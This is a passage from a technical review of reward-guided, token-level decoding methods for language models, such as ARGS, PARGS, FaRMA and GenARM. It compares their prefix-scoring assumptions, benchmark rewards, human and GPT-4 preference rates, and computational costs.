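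*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) measures the correlation between partial and final rewards separately for each of 100 prompts, using many responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It finds that the two are positively correlated. This supports speculative rejection, which saves computation by dropping weak responses early.

The correlation between partial and final scores is only weak evidence that a reward model can guide the choice of each token. Separately sampled responses can differ from their first words onwards, so they may have little text in common when they are compared. ARGS compares candidates that are identical except for the last token, and it needs the scores of "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is risky" to differ in the right direction and by the right amount. Score differences also seem to shrink as a response goes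 on. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of reward among sampled candidates fell by nearly 46 percent from the first block to the second and by more than 75 percent by the fourth. The correlation with the final score is therefore highest where the candidates' scores differ least.

A suitable test would take one prefix and its ten most likely next tokens, have the reference model complete the text many times after each token, and compare the average final rewards with the reward model's immediate scores. None of these groups reports such a test.

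All of these correlations also compare a reward model with itself. A model that scored the worse summary higher at every length would have a perfect correlation and no agreement with human readers. So a correlation of 0.97 at three quarters of the maximum length doesn't contradict the 50 percent human agreement that Rashid and colleagues found on summaries cut to 75 percent.

### Tokens, blocks and sentences

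Differences in the unit of text explain much of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues need good scores only at natural breaks and Quamar and colleagues only every 32 tokens, while ARGS needs them after every token, even in the middle of a phrase or word. Li and colleagues describe their assumption as weaker than the tokenwise one, and it is compatible with Theorem 1. Finished answers end at natural breaks, so a prefix that stops at one resembles the reward model's training data more than a prefix that stops after "the".

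Scoring text one token at a time also raises a technical problem. If the language model and the reward model split text into tokens differently, adding one token to the language model's sequence may not lengthen the reward model's sequence. Li and colleagues found that passing text between such models lowered the quality of ARGS. This failure would look like bad prefix scores, but the reward model's training doesn't cause it.

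Xie and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of step lengths. They ran the same beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, with steps of one token and with steps of 30 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 54.0 percent without guidance. Guided by an ordinary reward model, it solved 54.5 percent with one-token steps and 57.5 percent with 30-token steps. With greedy ARGS, it solved 45.5 percent. On HH-RLHF prompts, the longer steps raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win-or-tie rate from 61.7 to 68.0 percent.

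Ordinary reward models may fail on single tokens and handle longer pieces better, but that is probably not the only reason longer steps help. If it were, a reward model trained on prefixes should narrow the gap between one-token and longer steps, and SPRM, which is trained that way, widened it. SPRM's rates on HH-RLHF were 62.3 percent with one-token steps and 74.3 percent with 30-token steps, and on GSM8K the advantage of longer steps grew from 3 points to 4. Another possible reason is that 30-token candidates differ more from one another, which makes them easier for any reward model to tell apart.

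Reward models' scores for partial text may be unreliable even at natural breaks. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracks an ordinary reward model's score sentence by sentence through two high-scoring responses, and describes its scores for partial text as "chaotic and not accurate". Li and colleagues would expect good scores at the ends of sentences. But two responses are limited evidence, and a score that fluctuates isn't necessarily wrong. A sound score for a prefix should change when new words change how good the finished response is likely to be. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model trained to give coherent scores as a response unfolds. When the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, the score falls after the answer opens with "It is" and rises sharply when "Rome" appears. Distinguishing such changes from noise would require completing the same prefix many times,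 and *TreeBoN*'s sentence-by-sentence scores follow only one ending for each prefix.

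## Comparisons of the generated text and its cost

Rashid and colleagues tested whether better prefix scores lead to better text in summaries, dialogue, general instructions and translation. The figures here come from the third version of the 2024 paper, revised in September 2025.

### PARGS against other methods

For TL;DR summaries, a DeBERTa reward model (about 0.3 billion parameters) guided GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion). For HH-RLHF dialogue, a DeBERTa model guided Llama 2 (7 billion). For UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) guided Zephyr (7 billion). A different reward model, trained on full responses, then scored 100 outputs from each method. The table gives average rewards and standard errors, which are comparable only within a column.

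| Method | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
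| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | – | – |

(The 0.01 for controlled decoding is probably a misprint, since the other errors in that column are about ten times larger.)

On TL;DR, PARGS scores 0.79 points higher than ARGS (p = 0.000005 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods prompt by prompt). PARGS also beats Best-of-10 (p = 0.008) and roughly ties with PPO. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS one in 73 percent of comparisons.

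The results on the other two tasks are less favourable to PARGS. On HH-RLHF, it leads ARGS by 0.09 points, with p = 0.46. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because they approach 1 where PARGS does worse, so 0.46 is close to the 0.5 expected if there were no difference. Against DPO on the same task, p = 0.99, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's answer 59 percent of the time and PARGS's 27 percent. On UltraFeedback, PARGS beats ARGS with p = 0.04, which is weak evidence because it is one of fifteen such tests. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS by 49 to 40 percent on HH-RLHF and by 42 to 35 percent on UltraFeedback; the rest were ties.

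Best-of-10 is far ahead on both tasks. Its reward may be inflated if the same reward model chose and judged its answers, but GPT-4 also preferred it to PARGS, by 53 to 36 percent on HH-RLHF and 52 to 29 on UltraFeedback. PARGS's win over DPO on UltraFeedback means less, because DPO is a poor baseline there: its fine-tuning lowered the reward below the unguided model's.

Six people also rated UltraFeedback answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had written them. Each comparison had 20 evaluations. PARGS won 9, tied 10 and lost 1 against ARGS, won 10 and lost 6 against controlled decoding, and won 12 and lost 3 against DPO. If the ratings are independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 9 to 1 about 2 percent of the time. The comparison with ARGS is the best evidence for PARGS outside TL;DR, though it rests on the ten evaluations that weren't ties.

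The translation test used Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, as both language model and reward model. Each training pair consisted of an English-to-German translation and a human correction of it, with the correction treated as the better one. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, ordinary greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4 and greedy PARGS 33.2. The uncertainty on each figure is about 3.5, so the ranking is tentative. The data suit prefix training unusually well because a correction often matches the original translation up to the first mistake, so the two prefixes first differ at the token the generator must choose correctly.

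### How much of the gain comes from prefix training

PARGS differs from ARGS in two ways. It uses prefix training, and it samples tokens instead of picking the highest-scoring one. The greedy version of PARGS separates their effects. On TL;DR, prefix training adds 0.49 points and sampling adds another 0.30. On HH-RLHF, prefix training adds nothing and sampling adds 0.09. On UltraFeedback, prefix training accounts for the whole 0.20-point gain. Each average has a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2, so much of this variation could be noise.

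The greedy comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix labels. For TL;DR, Rashid and colleagues trained a pretrained reward model on prefixes for an additional epoch. If ARGS used the pretrained model unchanged, PARGS got extra training as well as a different loss. A fair control would train the ARGS reward model for an additional epoch on full responses.

A test of training-set size makes this control more important. The group varied the number of prefix pairs it sampled relative to the number of full-response pairs in the TL;DR data.

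| Prefix pairs | PARGS reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.64 ± 0.22 | 1 hour |
| 1.5× | 2.32 ± 0.19 | 1.5 hours |
| 2× | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 2 hours |
| 3× | 2.23 ± 0.20 | 3 hours |

With equal numbers of prefix pairs and full pairs, PARGS scores only 0.07 above ARGS, even with sampling. Nearly all of its advantage appears when the number of prefix pairs increases by half.

The settings at generation time matter even more. With ten candidates per step, raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 lifted the average summary reward from −0.02 to 3.88, and raising it to 2.5 brought it down to 2.65. These swings are larger than the gap between PARGS and ARGS, so the comparison depends on how well the group tuned each method. (The 3.88 also conflicts with the 2.36 in the main results, which seem to use the same settings. A different judge or set of prompts could explain it.)

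### One call for the whole vocabulary

PARGS calls the reward model ten times for every token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that this adds 47 percent to the computation when DeBERTa guides the 7-billion-parameter model, and 430 percent when it guides GPT-2 Large. Best-of-10 always adds 900 percent. Tokenwise guidance therefore adds relatively little computation when the reward model is much smaller than the language model. By the same arithmetic, a reward model of equal size would add 1,000 percent, slightly more than Best-of-10.

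FaRMA removes the repeated calls to the reward model. An ordinary reward model has a single output, so the generator must append each candidate token and run the network again. FaRMA's final layer has one output per vocabulary token, like a language model's, so a single run on the prompt and prefix scores every possible next token. This also makes its training target, the best completion of each prefix, practical to learn, because finding the highest-scoring next token takes one run instead of tens of thousands. But the scores apply to only one vocabulary, so a FaRMA model can't directly guide a language model that splits text differently.

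In the follow-up, Rashid and colleagues tested FaRMA with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 TL;DR posts and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. FaRMA's reward models were the same size as the language models. Times in minutes are for the whole set of prompts, and call counts include calls to both the language model and the reward model.

| Method | TL;DR reward | Minutes | Calls per summary | HH-RLHF reward | Minutes |
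|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | – | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 663 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 657 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 642 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 338 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 107 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | – | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 |
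| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | – | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

The clearest result is FaRMA's speed, which is about six times faster than PARGS on both tasks. FaRMA's reward exceeds that of PARGS by 0.49 on TL;DR, about twice the standard error of the difference, but by only 0.17 on HH-RLHF. Its HH-RLHF answers were also longer, at about 90 tokens against 77 for PARGS and 72 for ARGS, and reward models often give longer answers higher scores. A half-size FaRMA model scored 1.41 on HH-RLHF, the same as ARGS, in 3 minutes. On UltraFeedback, with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, FaRMA scored −1.20 and ARGS −1.35, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3.

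PARGS's lead over ARGS has shrunk from 0.79 points on TL;DR to 0.10, which is less than the standard error of either average. The two gaps aren't on the same scale because the models and the judge changed between the papers, but the second is too small to count as a replication. PARGS had no lead in an outside test, *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, which used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to correct grammar: ARGS averaged 2.98, PARGS 2.96 and FaRMA 3.53. FaRMA's advantage was significant against ARGS (p = 0.038) but not quite against PARGS (p = 0.054).

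CARDS can get a higher reward than FaRMA if it runs longer. With a stricter threshold for accepting each segment, it reached 2.60 on TL;DR in 78 minutes and 2.81 on HH-RLHF in 50 minutes. Rashid and colleagues set its main threshold to DPO's average reward from the judge, which makes sense only if CARDS's own reward model uses the same scale as the judge. If the judge and CARDS's reward model are the same model, CARDS was optimizing the score used to rank it.

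Some of the high-reward text was odd. Ten CARDS answers to the same HH-RLHF prompt had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA. In one example, CARDS answers a question about being morally good with a passage on an HIV protein, while FaRMA's answer recommends a book that it wrongly attributes to John Rawls. In a TL;DR example, a woman complains that she always has to suggest plans with her boyfriend. Only the PPO and Best-of-N summaries get this right. The other five, including FaRMA's, also describe the boyfriend as the one suggesting plans.

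The training times weaken the economic case for guidance, at least for models this small. For TL;DR, FaRMA's reward model took 70 minutes to train on four A40 graphics cards, or 280 card-minutes. DPO took 150 minutes on one A40, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. DPO also generated text faster, and its text received about the same reward. Guidance could still be worthwhile if one reward model serves several language models, or steers one much larger than itself.

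### A reward model that is a language model

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, avoid both inherited labels and repeated calls. Their reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and a response's reward is the log-probability that π_r gives it:

r(y|x) = log π_r(token 1 | x) + log π_r(token 2 | x, token 1) + …

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses, with these sums (times a constant) as the scores. This form doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Subtracting log Σ exp(r), summed over all responses to a prompt, turns any set of rewards into log-probabilities, and the loss stays the same because every response to that prompt is shifted by the same amount.

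GenARM's next-token probabilities under π_r must add up to one at every step, so token rewards can no longer shift arbitrarily between positions, a freedom that Theorem 1 relies on. The rewards of all finished responses therefore determine the probability of every prefix. To choose a token, GenARM multiplies each candidate's probability under π_ref by its probability under π_r raised to a power that sets the strength of guidance, so each model runs once per token.

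These prefix scores have a definite meaning, but they don't generally reproduce the RLHF policy. The probability π_r gives a prefix counts every possible completion, however unlikely the reference model is to write it. In the earlier "Yes" and "No" example, suppose there is one possible "Yes" answer, with reward 2, and ten possible "No" answers, each with reward 0. With all weights at 1, the RLHF policy opens with "Yes" 88 percent of the time. An exact GenARM reward model gives "Yes" a probability of 7.4/17.4, so the generator opens with it 42 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that their reward models can express any RLHF policy over whole responses, but sampling token by token doesn't in general reproduce that policy. The distortion may be smaller in practice, since they start π_r from a fine-tuned language model that already gives most strings almost no probability.

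On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models as both the reward model and the model it guided, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS by 65 to 26 percent, to CARDS by 55 to 40, and to DPO by 48 to 45. Xu and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. GenARM beat Best-of-16 at every size, and at 70 billion it achieved more than 70 percent of the improvement that DPO got from fine-tuning the large model directly.

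ARGS often produced gibberish in the longer answers of this test. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which introduces another token-level method, similarly reports that its ARGS baseline needed a reward weight of 0.4 instead of 1.5 to stay coherent when a small reward model guided a larger language model.

Xu and colleagues' timings are harder to reconcile with those in the follow-up. They measured 7.3 seconds for 128 tokens with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 87 with CARDS. In the follow-up, making one call per token was six times faster than making ten, as ARGS does, and CARDS was faster than ARGS. Batching the ten candidates could explain ARGS's speed in Xu and colleagues' measurements, and CARDS's time depends heavily on its threshold. Call counts are a more stable measure than running time, though they ignore the size of each model.

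### Reasoning and safety in 2026

Later work has extended token-level guidance to new goals. *UniARM* (2026) adapts GenARM's kind of reward model to several preferences at once. In *TARo*, Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply guidance to reasoning. They train a reward model on step-by-step mathematical solutions and add a small learned router that sets the reward model's weight at each token. ARGS, PARGS and GenARM keep this weight fixed throughout a response.

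According to a summary by WisPaper (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved 32.0 percent of MATH500, a set of competition problems, without guidance, 49.2 percent with GenARM and 54.4 percent with TARo. The router seems to help most outside mathematics. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, GenARM lowered the model's score from 17.3 to 10.8, while TARo raised it to 20.8. With a constant weight, a mathematical reward model influences even text outside its domain, and the router can reduce that influence. Rai and colleagues also found that a router and reward model trained with small models could guide larger ones without retraining, up to 70 billion parameters according to WisPaper.

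*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026), which cites both of Rashid and colleagues' papers, is less encouraging. Its method, LARA, aims to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping average harm within a limit τ. LARA scores helpfulness, r, with one model and harm, c, with another, then combines the scores into a single reward, r − λc, where λ is the weight given to harm. Raising λ lowers the average harm of the ideal RLHF policy, so a binary search can find the value at which average harm just meets the limit. The search uses 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each from the frozen model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, a limit of −4 gave a λ of 0.6, a limit of −4.5 gave 17.4, and a limit of −5 could not be met.

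The combined reward can be used with any decoding method. For tokenwise methods, the weight in that reward is only a heuristic because these methods don't match the exact RLHF policy, as Chittepu and colleagues note, citing the 2024 paper.

Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, using a Llama model. They also tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 256 prompts, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama only to measure computational demands. Other 7-billion-parameter models scored the answers. By these scores, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q (the version of controlled decoding that learns from one-token extensions) were less helpful than the unguided model, but also less harmful. Best-of-20 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that left the model frozen, and Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model, did better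 still. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, CD-Q was the strongest tokenwise method, while ARGS and PARGS remained poor on helpfulness. PARGS performed so much like ARGS on the Llama model that Chittepu and colleagues left it out of the Qwen comparison.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute PARGS's weakness to its assumption that a prefix should get the same label as the full response. Their settings may also have contributed, since they used 50 candidates at each step and a reward weight of 2. In Rashid and colleagues' summarization tests with the same weight, PARGS's reward fell from 3.88 with 10 candidates to 2.21 with 15. Chittepu and colleagues borrowed FaRMA's one-call design to speed up CD-Q but didn't test FaRMA itself, so their results don't show whether its best-completion scores would have done better than CD-Q's averages.
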